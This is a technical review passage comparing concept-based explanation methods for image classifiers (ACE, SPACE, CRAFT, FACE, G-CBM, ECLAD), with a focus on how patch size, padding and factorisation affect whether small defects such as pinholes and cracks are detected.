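| ACE, 50 | 127 pixels | 7.1 times | 42 pixels |
| ACE, 80 | 101 pixels | 8.9 times | 54 pixels |
| ACE, 200 | 64 pixels | 14.1 times | 85 pixels |
| SPACE, 9 by 9 | 100 pixels | none | 6 pixels, 81 copies |
| SPACE, 18 by 18 | 50 pixels | none | 6 pixels, 324 copies |

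In ACE, a finer division isolates the pinhole better but also distorts it more. Because ACE normally pools three resolutions, the same pinhole enters the clustering step as spots of 23, 42 and 54 pixels. Real superpixels also vary in area. If SLIC draws one tightly around a 6-pixel pinhole and another around a 60-pixel bolt hole, both holes fill the frame after enlargement, and the two pictures no longer show which hole is the pinhole.

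A simple filter shows why a network may respond differently to the enlarged spot. The filter compares the average brightness of a 6-pixel area with that of a ring around it, so it responds strongly to a dark 6-pixel spot. In the middle of an 85-pixel spot, the area and the ring are equally dark, and the response is zero. At the spot's edge the filter responds only weakly, because enlargement has spread the change in brightness from one pixel to about 14. Filters of this kind keep their size after training. If a network is trained only on 6-pixel pinholes, nothing in training favours a second filter for large ones, and the network may treat the enlarged pinhole as an ordinary hole.

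How much enlarging a patch matters depends on how the network was trained. Many networks for everyday photographs are trained on random crops enlarged to full size, so their training includes objects at many scales. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) cuts 64-pixel squares from 224-pixel images and enlarges them 3.5 times, on the grounds that this training has already exposed the network to similar enlargements. The training crops usually cover at least 8% of the picture, which limits enlargement to about 3.5 times, so an enlargement of 14 times is far outside the usual range.

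### Grey padding and the edges of cracks

Cracks raise a different problem because they are thin dark lines with sharp edges, and superpixel borders tend to run along such edges. A crack may end up in a sliver of its own or at the rim of a larger patch. In both cases, ACE replaces the concrete beyond the border with flat grey. This removes some of the contrast between the crack and the concrete, and adds an edge between concrete and grey that was never on the part. Stretching can make this worse. If ACE stretches a sliver 100 pixels long and 10 pixels wide into a square, the crack becomes ten times as wide relative to its length.

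Other researchers have found that networks do respond to such filling. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) gives an example in which a convolutional network chose the wrong class when a small part of the image was hidden, whichever part it was. The network seemed to base its answer on the pattern of hidden areas instead of the rest of the image. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) adds that the outline of a hidden area can reveal the class. Networks trained on many images with grey areas handled grey filling well, though they could still use the outline. For ACE, this suggests that patches may form a cluster because their outlines are alike, whatever they contain. Posada-Moreno and colleagues suspected this when ACE did badly on small marks on leather.

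However, hiding the surroundings keeps outside information out of a segment's activations. Otherwise, a "crack" concept might really be a concept of the wall around the crack. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024) describes a later method that still fills the area around each segment with zeros and enlarges the result.

### How SPACE keeps the original size

SPACE first cuts each image into equal squares. Cutting the 900-pixel-wide image into 18 slices in each direction produces 324 squares, each 50 pixels wide. The borders don't depend on what the picture shows, so a square containing a crack usually includes concrete on both sides of it, though a border can cut through a defect by chance.

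The method then keeps only squares that the network appears to use. It computes a Grad-CAM map for the class and gives each square the score

ψ = (sum of the importance values in the square) / (number of pixels in the square with importance above zero)

and keeps the top 10%, here about 32 squares. The denominator favours small, intense areas. If 100 of a square's 2,500 pixels have an importance of 0.9 and the rest have none, the square scores 0.9, and it outranks a square with 0.5 everywhere. With an ordinary average, the first square would score only 0.036.

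SPACE then repeats each selected square 18 times across and 18 times down to fill the frame without rescaling the square. It records the activations at the network's final dense layer and reduces them to 30 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums that preserve most of the variation. It then clusters the results with OPTICS, an algorithm that finds dense groups of any shape, does not require the number of groups in advance and can leave out isolated points.

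SPACE also changes the random images that TCAV uses for comparison. Posada-Moreno and colleagues object that ACE compares enlarged patches with whole, untouched images. A linear classifier can separate those two sets by blur and grey padding alone, and TCAV then measures the importance of the padding. SPACE cuts its random squares from images of the other classes and tiles them the same way as the concept patches, so both sets contain the same kind of seams.

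Tiling repeats a pinhole without changing its size. The pinhole covers 0.004% of the original photograph, and its 324 copies cover 1.4% of the tiled image. In a network that averages its last feature map, the repetition counteracts the dilution that makes small features hard to detect. But no real casting has 324 identical pinholes in a regular grid, so SPACE, too, gives the network images unlike any in its training data.

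### Concrete, metal nuts and castings

Posada-Moreno and colleagues trained VGG-16, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 networks ten times each on public images of concrete, metal nuts and leather. They ran ACE and SPACE on every network and judged whether each concept showed the defect that defined the class. The table gives averages over the ten networks of each type. ACE used its usual mixture of 15, 50 and 80 superpixels, and the ranges for SPACE cover all the slice counts they tried.

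| Images and network | Share of concepts showing the defect, ACE | Share, SPACE | Such concepts per run, ACE | Per run, SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete, DenseNet-121 | 0.45 | 0.94–1.00 | 6.3 | 3.0–11.8 |
| Concrete, ResNet-18 | 0.63 | 0.86–0.89 | 8.3 | 3.6–11.5 |
| Concrete, VGG-16 | 0.83 | 0.87–0.95 | 12.4 | 5.1–15.0 |
| Metal nuts, DenseNet-121 | 0.36 | 0.43–1.00 | 3.7 | 0.9–1.3 |
| Metal nuts, ResNet-18 | 0.23 | 0.70–1.00 | 2.4 | 0.8–1.0 |
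| Metal nuts, VGG-16 | 0.37 | 0.57–1.00 | 3.8 | 0.7–1.0 |
| Leather, DenseNet-121 | 0.09 | 0.53–1.00 | 0.9 | 0.8–1.1 |
| Leather, ResNet-18 | 0.11 | 0.13–0.45 | 1.0 | 0.3–0.7 |
| Leather, VGG-16 | 0.11 | 0.38–0.58 | 1.1 | 0.8–1.1 |

SPACE has the higher share of concepts that show the defect in every case, but ACE found more such concepts on the nuts and about as many on the leather. SPACE mainly helps the user by returning fewer irrelevant concepts. With ACE on leather, a person would have to look through nine or ten concepts to find about one with the red mark. The gap in shares is smallest for VGG-16 on concrete, where the cracks run across whole images and hardly count as small features.

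The team also examined single runs. For concrete, they used a VGG-16 network that classified 99.9% of the test images correctly. SPACE returned one concept with tiles 70 pixels wide and one with tiles 35 pixels wide, and both showed cracks and scored 1.0. The ACE runs used 15, 50 and 200 superpixels. About 80% of ACE's concepts showed plain concrete, and more than 48% scored 0.0. ACE's best score was 0.61, and its top concepts at 200 superpixels contained no cracks.

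Concepts that show plain concrete should score low for the class "cracked", but most of ACE's crack concepts also scored close to 0.0. Taken literally, this means that a step towards "crack" makes the network less likely to report a crack, which is hard to believe when the network is right 99.9% of the time. Posada-Moreno and colleagues attribute the low scores to the way ACE segments images and then pads and enlarges the patches. The grey padding may have this effect because it resembles smooth, undamaged concrete. If it dominates the patches, the direction that TCAV learns from them could point away from cracks.

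The team computed TCAV at the network's final dense layer. If only a linear step lies between that layer and the class score, the gradient is the same for every image, so each repetition of the test gives exactly 0 or 1. TCAV's average of 0.61 would then mean that the learned direction pointed towards "cracked" in 61% of the repetitions, not that the network relied on cracks 39% less than SPACE's score of 1.0 suggested.

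The photographs of metal nuts are 700 pixels wide, and the class studied, nuts with coloured stains, had only 22 images. SPACE found the stains with both 100-pixel and 50-pixel tiles. The smaller tiles produced 18 concepts, compared with 3 for the larger ones. Some of the 18 were less relevant, but the most important still showed stains. ACE produced high-scoring concepts containing the red marks with 15 and 200 superpixels, but not with 50.

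Patch size alone cannot explain that gap, because a superpixel at 50 per image is about 99 pixels wide, almost the same as the SPACE tiles that worked. The gap also looks like an accident of the particular run. Across the ten networks of each type, ACE found an average of 1.2 to 1.7 stain concepts per run with 50 superpixels, but only 0.1 to 0.6 with 15. The single runs used different SLIC settings from the averaged ones, which may be why 15 superpixels did better in them.

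The castings came from a real inspection project of the company Deevio. There were 139 images of sound parts and 141 of defective ones, mostly with pinholes, and the classifier labeled every test image correctly. SPACE found seven concepts with 100-pixel tiles and eight with 50-pixel tiles. In each run, all but one concept scored between 0.71 and 1.0, and pinholes were among the top two.

No ACE concept isolated the pinholes. With 15 superpixels, ACE gave high scores to large pieces of the part, some of which contained a yellow line along an edge. With 50 and 200 superpixels, it returned pieces of background and metal, most of which had low scores. Someone who relied on ACE would have concluded that the network used the yellow line and ignored the pinholes.

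SPACE found the yellow lines too, along with letters on the back of the part. Neither is related to casting quality. An expert on the process told the team that the defective parts had come from a different mould, with a slightly different shape and different letters. The network could therefore recognise the mould instead of the defect, a mistake known as target leakage. The test images had the same flaw, so the network's perfect test score did not reveal the problem. Once the team knew about the leak, they could correct it. ACE had exposed part of the leak, but not the letters.

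Because of the leak, a network could reach 100% by recognising the mould, without using pinholes, so ACE's failure to find them does not by itself prove an error. SPACE gives two pieces of evidence that the network did use them. The Grad-CAM map ranked squares with pinholes highly, and the TCAV score was high. Both results depend on the gradient of the same class score, so they are not independent. Posada-Moreno and colleagues did not report the direct test of removing the pinholes from the images.

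### How much of the difference comes from scale

SPACE differs from ACE in the shape of the patches, the Grad-CAM selection, the tiling, the clustering algorithm and the random images. The study has no ablation, an experiment that changes one step at a time, so it can't show how much of the improvement comes from preserving scale. Running SPACE with enlarged squares instead of tiled ones would have isolated that effect. The team also didn't measure how sensitive their networks were to size, for example by enlarging a pinhole in an image and recording the change in the score.

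The Grad-CAM selection alone could explain much of SPACE's higher share of relevant concepts. SPACE discards 90% of the squares before clustering, which removes most of the plain concrete. ACE clusters everything and relies on the scores to rank irrelevant concepts low, so a count that ignores the scores puts ACE at a disadvantage.

SPACE may also benefit from taking its random squares only from the other classes. On concrete, this means TCAV compares tiles from cracked images with tiles from uncracked ones. A network that separates the two classes almost perfectly will very probably also separate these tiles, along a direction that raises the score for "cracked". We should therefore expect a TCAV score close to 1.0 for any tile with a visible crack.

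The team compared SPACE only with ACE, and did not run ACE quite as Ghorbani and colleagues had. The team took activations from a different layer and added principal component analysis before the clustering. On the castings, they also tested 15, 50 and 200 superpixels separately, although ACE's standard mixture of three resolutions had given the highest share of relevant concepts in eight of the nine comparisons on public images. The pinhole result, the most relevant to small features, rests on three ACE runs and two SPACE runs.

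Posada-Moreno and colleagues judged by eye whether a concept showed the defect. Cracks and red stains are easy to recognise, and for the nuts the team had masks marking the defects. But grey-padded superpixels look so different from grids of repeated squares that the judges could always tell which method had produced a concept.

Finally, the Grad-CAM map that selects the squares is coarse. In ResNet-18, neighbouring cells of the last grid lie 32 pixels apart, so a 50-pixel square spans about one and a half cells. The map can show roughly where a pinhole is, and because SPACE keeps about 32 squares per image, the square containing the pinhole does not have to rank first. But if the map misses the pinhole entirely, as Grad-CAM missed most lung lesions in the chest X-rays, that square never reaches the clustering step, and the user would have no sign that anything was missing.

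### Slice size, seams and later remedies

SPACE users choose the number of slices. Posada-Moreno and colleagues warn that squares smaller than the defect give poor results, and the averages for the metal nuts support this. With 5 slices in each direction (squares 140 pixels wide), every concept showed the stains for all three types of network. With 8 slices (88 pixels), the share of concepts showing the stains fell to 0.43 for DenseNet-121, 0.70 for ResNet-18 and 0.65 for VGG-16. Users therefore need a rough idea of the defect's size beforehand, which is awkward for a method meant to discover what a network has learned.

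The team also warns about seams. An 18 by 18 tiling has 17 vertical and 17 horizontal seams, and if opposite edges of the square differ in brightness, each seam appears as a straight line across the whole image. The team considers this harmless for most inspection tasks, since defects rarely look like seams, but advises against using SPACE where they do. By that rule, SPACE is safer to use for pinholes than for straight scratches or joints between panels. The matched random squares help because they have seams too, but not if the seams make the network report a defect in both sets.

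Some of the same researchers soon moved to their own method, ECLAD, which needs no cut-out patches. *Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0* (2023) adapts it to textiles, carbon fibre and solar modules. On the solar modules, the three most important concepts matched the labelled faults: missing panels, broken panels and foreign objects.

Others have kept the patches but replaced the grey filling. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) uses a special mask for convolutional networks, meant to reduce the noise that ordinary filling adds. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) pass the segment's outline through the network with the image. At every layer, the network keeps only activations from inside the outline, apart from a narrow border that the first layer fills with the average of neighbouring pixels. The segment stays at its original size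 and position, without grey padding or seams.

Elisha and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison, which the SPACE study lacks. They put ACE's procedure for building concept directions into their own system, ConEx, and left the rest unchanged. To test the resulting heat maps, they restored an image's pixels in order of importance and measured how quickly the network's confidence returned. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the score was 59.21 with their own procedure and 57.45 with ACE's. The difference is small, as one might expect for everyday photographs and a network trained on objects of many sizes, and it is weak evidence about pinholes. ConEx would probably miss pinholes, because it discards concepts that cover less than 20% of the object.

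## Crop size in concept extraction by matrix factorisation

ACE and SPACE assign each patch to one cluster, so a patch of plain metal with one pinhole has to join either the metal or the pinholes. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) instead represents each crop as a weighted sum of concepts, so one crop can contain several concepts in different amounts. This should help with small features, which nearly always share a crop with something larger, but whether it does depends on how much of the crop the feature fills and how often it occurs.

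### From crops to concepts

CRAFT explains one class at a time, starting from images that the network assigned to that class. These include images it misclassified, since the purpose is to learn what the network responds to. The method cuts square crops from the images and enlarges them to the network's input size. Square crops need no grey filling, and Fel and colleagues expect the enlargement to do little harm because networks now commonly train on enlarged crops.

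The network turns each crop into a grid of activations, and CRAFT averages every feature map over the grid. This leaves *p* numbers per crop, none of them negative if the layer ends by replacing negative values with zero. The lists for *n* crops form a matrix A with *n* rows and *p* columns. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates A by the product of two much smaller matrices:

minimise ½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖², with U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

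Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Each of the *r* columns of W is one concept, written as *p* activations. Each row of U represents one crop, and its *r* coefficients are the amounts of each concept in that crop. Because no entry is negative, concepts can only add to one another. For example, if a crop contains 0.8 of "saw blade" and 0.3 of "tree trunk", no third concept can cancel part of either.

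Fel and colleagues extracted 25 concepts per class. CRAFT illustrates each concept with the crops that have the highest coefficients for it. For the class "chain saw", the main concepts seemed to be the engine, the blade, human heads, vegetation, jeans and tree trunks, so part of the network's evidence came from the people who use chainsaws and the places where they use them. CRAFT can also draw a heat map of one concept in one image by tracing the concept's coefficient back to the pixels. This map could locate a feature more precisely than the crop does, but only if one of the extracted concepts represents that feature.

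The averaging step weakens the response to small features. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* used nearly the same method, with 16 evenly spaced 64-pixel crops from each of 100 images. Even after such a crop is enlarged, the 3-pixel spot from the earlier example is much narrower than a cell in the last grid of a ResNet-50. If only one of the grid's 49 cells responds to the spot, averaging divides the response by 49.

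### Why a rare small feature gets no concept of its own

In a toy example with invented numbers, CRAFT has 10,000 crops, and the activations of each have length 10 (the square root of the sum of their squares). In 100 of the crops, a pinhole adds a component of length 1 in a direction that no other pattern shares. The squared lengths of all the crops add up to 10,000 × 10² = 1,000,000. Leaving out the pinhole adds a squared error of 100 × 1² = 100, which is 0.01% of that total.

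With only 25 concepts, the error falls most when they represent patterns with large totals. Suppose a slight variation in the metal's brightness is half as strong as the pinhole but appears in 5,000 crops. Its total is 5,000 × 0.5² = 1,250. A concept for brightness therefore lowers the error more than twelve times as much as a concept for pinholes, even if the network's answer depends on the pinhole and not on brightness.

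In general, the feature's share of the total is

f · (a / L)²

where *f* is the fraction of crops that contain the feature, *a* is the length of its component and *L* is the length of a crop's activations. Smaller crops increase this share, though less than one might expect. Assume that each image has one pinhole, that the crops do not overlap, and that *a* is proportional to the share of the crop the pinhole fills. Halving the width of the crops produces four times as many, but still only one per image has the pinhole, so *f* falls to a quarter. The pinhole now fills four times as much of its crop, so *a*² rises sixteenfold. The share goes up by a factor of four, from 0.01% to 0.04%.

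Kuybeda, Malah and Barzohar (2007), in *Rank Estimation and Redundancy Reduction of High-Dimensional Noisy Signals*, demonstrated the underlying problem in a simulation modelled on hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths at every pixel. They generated 100,000 noisy vectors of 100 numbers each. All but one were mixtures of the same five patterns, and the remaining one had a pattern of its own. They then applied singular value decomposition, which minimises the same squared error as NMF but allows negative entries.

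Six components could have represented all six patterns, but the method often represented the rare one badly. It became reliable only when the rare vector's squared length was about 140 times that of the noise around it. In the real images that Kuybeda and colleagues examined, the ratio was at most 30. With five components the problem was worse, because the common patterns took up all of them. *GSVD-NMF* (2024) describes the same outcome for NMF, where some features go missing or merge into other components if there are fewer components than features.

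Kuybeda and colleagues address this by minimising the largest error of any single vector instead of the total. In the toy example, this ranks the pinhole concept above the brightness concept, because the largest error for a crop is 1² without the pinhole concept and only 0.5² without the brightness concept. However, such a rule would also keep a concept for a lens smear that appears in one photograph, the kind of accident ACE tries to exclude by discarding rare clusters.

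### What the recursive step can recover

CRAFT can split a concept that mixes several patterns. It takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for that concept, records their activations at an earlier layer and factorises those activations. Fel and colleagues reason that a classifier gradually merges the patterns of a class across its layers, so patterns that look alike at a late layer may still be distinct at an earlier one.

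In a test of the splitting step, 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people had to pick out the one crop in five that came from a different concept. The experts were right 70% of the time for ordinary concepts and 75% for split ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The others scored 61% and 67%, a difference that was just statistically significant. Asked whether a crop fitted better with the original concept or with the part split from it, both groups chose the part about three times in four. The split concepts are evidently more uniform, but the tests did not involve small features.

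Whether the step can recover a pinhole that had merged into a "metal" concept depends on how many pinhole crops it keeps. In the toy example, it keeps 1,000 of the 10,000 crops. If these include all 100 pinhole crops, the share of crops with a pinhole rises from 1% to 10%, and a separate concept becomes much more likely. If the selection is unrelated to pinholes, about 10 pinhole crops remain and the share stays at about 1%. The share may also fall, because a crop with a pinhole shows slightly less plain metal and could have a slightly lower "metal" coefficient.

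More importantly, recursion reuses the same crops, so it can't correct for crops that were too large. The pinhole fills the same share of each crop, and any detail lost in resizing is still missing. If CRAFT averages over the grid again, the dilution may increase, because earlier layers have finer grids. A single responding cell is one of 196 in a 14 by 14 grid, but one of 49 in a 7 by 7 grid. Recursion can still separate a small feature that later layers merged with something else, provided the feature is clear in the averaged activations and common among the selected crops.

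### Importance, insertion and deletion

Where TCAV ignores the size of an effect, Fel and colleagues measure how much the score varies when the concept does. They multiply each concept's coefficient by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuild the activations from the altered coefficients, run the rest of the network and record the output Y. The importance of concept *i* is its total Sobol index:

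Sᵢ = E[ Var(Y | all other multipliers fixed) ] / Var(Y)

This is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when every other concept is held fixed. It includes effects that concept *i* has only in combination with others. If the concepts add *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on to the score, the index becomes cᵢ² / Σ cⱼ². If one concept adds 1 and another adds 10, the first has an importance of only about 1%, because squaring makes weak contributions relatively smaller.

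One can check the ranking by removing concepts in order of importance and watching the network's output fall, or by starting with none and adding them back. Fel and colleagues did this on 100,000 ImageNet images with five random seeds. The output changed faster when they ordered concepts by Sobol index than by TCAV score.

Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, turned such curves into single numbers. Let Acc(k) be the network's accuracy after the *k* most important of *r* concepts have been set to zero. The deletion score is

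C-Del = (1 / (r + 1)) · Σₖ (Acc(0) − Acc(k)), for k from 1 to r

and a high value means that accuracy collapses early. The insertion score is the average height of the accuracy curve as concepts return, so a high value means that a few concepts are enough. A third number, the Gini index, measures how unevenly importance is spread. It is 0 if all concepts matter equally and, with 25 concepts, reaches 0.96 if one concept has all the importance.

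CRAFT's explanations help people in some tasks. In an experiment by Fel and colleagues, participants studied a network's answers along with explanations and then predicted its answers to new images. On a husky-or-wolf classifier with a known bias, participants who saw CRAFT's explanations were 1.53 times as accurate as those who saw none, compared with 1.15 times for ACE. The figures were 1.15 and 1.05 for a leaf classifier, and 0.87 and 0.78 for a classifier that separates two species of fox, where both methods made people less accurate. None of the three tasks varied the size of the features.

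### The crop-size test in FACE

FACE is a variant of CRAFT that addresses a weakness in the objective. NMF can rebuild activations closely and still change the network's answer. When Bhusal and colleagues fed CRAFT's rebuilt activations to a ResNet-34, it recognised only 40% of the train images, all of which it had classified correctly before. FACE therefore adds a penalty for changed predictions:

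minimise ½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ · KL(p ‖ q)

Here *p* and *q* are the class probabilities that the network computes from the original and the rebuilt activations. The KL divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), is zero when they agree and grows as they differ more. The number λ is the penalty's weight.

In principle, this could prevent the factorisation from leaving out the pinhole. If leaving it out changes the probability of "defective" from 0.9 to 0.1 in the 100 crops that contain it, the divergence for each of those crops is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76, which averages to 0.018 over all 10,000 crops. FACE still had an average divergence of 0.220 on ImageNet, so an error of that size would be noticeable, whereas the pinhole's share of the squared error is negligible.

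The penalty probably did not have this effect at the settings in the study. For the ResNet-34 on ImageNet, a table in *FACE* gives the same divergence, 0.302, for every λ from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵, and higher values for larger λ. Bhusal and colleagues used 10⁻⁵ for ImageNet and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, when they tested different numbers of concepts. At that strength, the penalty made no visible difference to the divergence it was meant to reduce. FACE did better than CRAFT on ImageNet, with a deletion score of 0.891 against 0.752, but the gain may come from something other than the penalty, such as better starting values for U and W. For the class "golf", these alone raised FACE's deletion score from 0.39 to 0.92.

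Bhusal and colleagues also varied the crop size, again with a ResNet-34 on ImageNet and COCO. Crops wider than about 60 pixels gave consistently better insertion, deletion and Gini scores, but the team warns that larger crops produce coarser concepts and may hide fine details that matter to the user. They chose 64 pixels, the size used in earlier work and close to the smallest that scored well.

### Whether the scores favour coarse concepts

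Choosing the crop size by these scores may lead to coarse concepts even when the network relies on fine ones. This goes further than the warning in *FACE*. It is an inference from how the scores work, and none of the studies discussed here tests it.

If crops were as large as the whole image, the activations of all the train images would be fairly similar, and NMF could describe most of them with one concept that amounts to "train". Inserting that concept would restore the right answer in almost all cases, deleting it would ruin the answer, and it would hold nearly all the importance. All three scores would be excellent, but the user would not learn which features of a train the network uses.

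The same applies to ordinary crops to a lesser degree, since a larger crop contains more of what identifies the class. In *CNNs Avoid Curse of Dimensionality by Learning on Patches* (2022), ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet patches 64, 96 and 128 pixels wide were 66.5%, 72.4% and 74.7% accurate, compared with 78.4% for whole images. *Out of the Black Box* (2018) reports that networks trained on whole images also give larger patches higher class probabilities on average. Concepts from larger crops should therefore make the accuracy curve recover sooner, whether or not they show which detail mattered.

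Rare features hardly affect the scores. If a concept decides the answer in 1% of the images, deleting it lowers accuracy, and changes the deletion score, by at most 0.01. By comparison, the gap between FACE and CRAFT on ImageNet was 0.139. A feature that never became a concept isn't tested at all, because only concepts are deleted. The Gini index makes the problem worse because it falls when importance spreads from one dominant concept to several lesser ones.

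The same reasoning applies to the number of concepts. Bhusal and colleagues tried between 5 and 50 concepts and found that insertion and deletion scores rose steeply up to 25 and then levelled off. Further concepts therefore add little to average accuracy, but they could still be useful, since a concept for a rare defect would also add little.

Another explanation for the crop-size result is that the larger crops really are better. Training crops usually cover at least 8% of the image area, which is a square about 63 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, so crops below 60 pixels would need more enlargement than was used in training. Their activations might then be unreliable, and the low scores for their concepts would be accurate. Small crops from photographs with more pixels need less enlargement, so they should score well if enlargement is the problem, but still score badly if the scores favour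 coarse content.

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) gives more basic reasons to distrust deletion scores. Setting a coefficient to zero may not remove a concept completely, and it may disturb others. It can also produce activations unlike those of any real image, and the network may respond to these unpredictably. Kumar and Ahuja propose instead measuring how closely a sum of the concept coefficients, weighted by importance, reproduces the network's output for every class. For a ResNet-50 that sorts objects into 101 classes, CRAFT's error was 0.878, where 0 is perfect. Completely random concepts had an error of 0.883, and the best method, a sparse autoencoder, had an error of 0.195.

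That result is weaker evidence against CRAFT than it seems, because CRAFT learns its concepts from images of one class and the test applies them to images of all classes. Kumar and Ahuja give this mismatch as a reason for the large errors. CRAFT's importance values are also shares of variance, which were not designed as weights in a sum. Giving CRAFT more concepts improved its results only slightly or made them worse. Like the scores it would replace, the new test averages over images, so it is no more sensitive to a rare small feature than they are.

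### Crop size in a classifier built on concepts

Hossain, Amirli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heatmaps*, built NMF concepts into the classifier itself. A concept bottleneck model scores a set of concepts, then classifies the image from those scores. Their version, G-CBM, finds its concepts as CRAFT does, by factorising a frozen, pretrained network's activations on image patches. For a new image, it computes how much of each concept every patch contains and gathers the patches that match each concept. It then passes the results to a small network that weighs the concepts against one another.

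The team tried six patch sizes from 48 to 112 pixels, each with five strides (the distance between neighbouring patches as a fraction of their width). They applied these 30 settings to four collections of images. HAM10000, PH2 and Derm7pt contain close-up photographs of skin, and the task is to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles. The fourth is a subset of ImageNet in which the task is to tell ambulances from recreational vehicles. Hossain and colleagues published four of the settings. The table gives the AUC, the same measure as the AUROC in the chest X-ray studies. The patch counts are for an image 224 pixels wide.

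| Patch width | Stride | Patches per image | HAM10000 | PH2 | Derm7pt | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 pixels | 0.50 | 64 | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.835 | 0.972 |
| 70 pixels | 0.50 | 25 | 0.928 | 0.910 | 0.863 | 0.984 |
| 96 pixels | 0.65 | 9 | 0.920 | 0.920 | 0.848 | 0.991 |
| 112 pixels | 0.50 | 9 | 0.924 | 0.910 | 0.845 | 0.989 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | – | – | 0.891 | 0.903 | 0.828 | 0.980 |

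The smallest patches did best on HAM10000 and worst on the ImageNet subset. They also had the lowest AUC of the four on Derm7pt, where the task is the same as on HAM10000, and PH2 shows no trend. These results don't support the conclusion that moles require attention to fine texture while vehicles require larger parts.

The differences are also hard to attribute to patch size. The 96-pixel row uses a different stride from the others, and even at a constant stride, the number of patches falls from 64 to 9 as patch size increases. Smaller patches therefore provide more examples for the factorisation and more evidence per image, and either could change the AUC. The full grid would allow comparisons at similar patch counts, but among the published rows, only the two largest sizes can be compared this way.

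Chance may also explain some of the differences between patch sizes, but it is unclear how much. The grid has no error margins. For its final models, which used other settings, the team reports a spread between three random seeds of 0.004 on HAM10000 and 0.002 on the ImageNet subset. The gaps between the smallest and largest patches, 0.013 and 0.017, are well above that. But the ordinary ResNet-50 varied more, by 0.011 and 0.004, and the gaps among the three larger patch sizes on HAM10000 are at most 0.008. The spread between seeds also doesn't show how much results depend on which images end up in the test set. PH2 has 200 images, of which about 30 were for testing. If six of those were melanomas, there would be 144 pairs of a melanoma and a mole, and the entire range of 0.020 would equal about three pairs.

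Even a reliable difference in AUC would not reveal which concepts the method had found. G-CBM describes concept *v* to its final network by the average

(1/n) · Σⱼ g(Xⱼ) · sⱼᵥ

taken over the *n* patches and followed by a fixed non-linear step. Here g(Xⱼ) is the complete list of activations for patch *j*, and sⱼᵥ is how much of the concept the patch contains. The final network thus receives the activations themselves, weighted by concept. If a tiny dark dot leaves a trace in a patch that counts as "plain skin", the trace arrives under the heading "plain skin" and can still affect the diagnosis. The AUC could stay high although no concept for the dot exists, and the explanation would credit the wrong one.

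G-CBM also sets low concept scores to zero before averaging. On PH2 this reduced the concepts used per image from ten to two, while the F1 score, which balances missed melanomas against false alarms, rose from 0.887 to 0.925. Low scores are often noise, but a small feature in a large patch would also produce a low score. Hossain and colleagues chose patches 70 pixels wide as their standard for all four collections. They acknowledge that the method needs sufficient resolution and that patch borders can cut through structures, which overlapping patches only partly prevent. As a next step, they suggest using image segmentation to place the patches.

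## Concepts from single pixels and object masks

Neither ECLAD nor HU-MCD uses a fixed patch size. ECLAD groups single pixels, while HU-MCD uses object masks from a segmentation model, a separate network that divides a picture into objects and parts. Both methods still have a lower limit on size. ECLAD's limit comes from the grids inside the network being explained, and HU-MCD's comes from a rule that discards small masks.

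### A descriptor for every pixel

In *ECLAD* (2022), Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe run each image through the network whole, at its normal input size. They record the feature maps of several layers (four in their experiments), enlarge every map to the size of the image and stack the results:

d(x) = [U(f₁(x)), U(f₂(x)), …, U(fₙ(x))]

fₗ(x) stands for the activations at layer *l*, and U is the enlargement. Each pixel's local aggregated descriptor is a long list of numbers that records how the network responded around that pixel at every chosen depth. The method doesn't need to cut, pad or stretch patches, so a pinhole reaches the network at the size it had in training.

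ECLAD then clusters the descriptors. Two images of 224 by 224 pixels produce 100,352 of them, so it uses a version of k-means that updates its centres from a small batch at a time. Each centre is a concept, and the team usually extracted ten. To locate a concept in a new image, ECLAD assigns every pixel to the nearest centre and marks the pixels that belong to the concept.

The score starts from the gradients of the class score, stacked in the same way as the activations. A pixel's sensitivity *s* is the product of its gradients and its descriptor, summed over the list. For a concept *c* and a class *k*, the contrast is

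CS(c, k) = (average *s* over the concept's pixels in images of class *k*) − (average *s* over its pixels in all other images)

For each concept, ECLAD takes the class contrast with the largest absolute value and divides it by the largest absolute value for any concept, so the top concept scores 1 or −1. Unlike TCAV's score, this score reflects the size of an effect. ECLAD averages over only the concept's own pixels, so a pinhole of nine pixels can score as highly as a large area of metal.

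Posada-Moreno and colleagues tried the method on a DenseNet-121 that grades diabetic retinopathy. The most important concept marked microaneurysms (importance 1.0), followed by hard exudates (0.8) and thin blood vessels (0.7). No concept corresponded to large haemorrhages. The result is encouraging for small features, but the team identified the concepts by eye. Without lesion outlines, they could not measure how many microaneurysms the concept covered or how much else it included.

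On a public collection of casting photographs, ECLAD put pinholes, scratches and deformed edges into one concept with a score of 1.0. Well-formed inner edges scored 0.49 and the background 0.0. An inspector would learn that the network relies on defects, but not whether it would notice a pinhole on a part with no other fault. Asking for more concepts might separate the defects, since the team found that doing so progressively split the important concepts.

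### What enlargement cannot restore

Enlarging a feature map to the size of the image adds no detail beyond that of its original grid. For a ResNet-18 with inputs 224 pixels wide, the four layers that ECLAD uses have the following grids.

| Layer group | Cells on a side | Width of a cell | Numbers in each pixel's descriptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56 | 4 pixels | 64 |
| Second | 28 | 8 pixels | 128 |
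| Third | 14 | 16 pixels | 256 |
| Fourth | 7 | 32 pixels | 512 |

ECLAD enlarges the maps by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells. Suppose a pinhole 3 pixels wide raises the value of a single cell in the fourth group. The enlarged map then shows a smooth hill about 64 pixels across that peaks at the centre of the cell, wherever in the cell the pinhole lies. In the first group, a similar hill is only 8 pixels across. Precise information about the pinhole's position must therefore come from the early layers.

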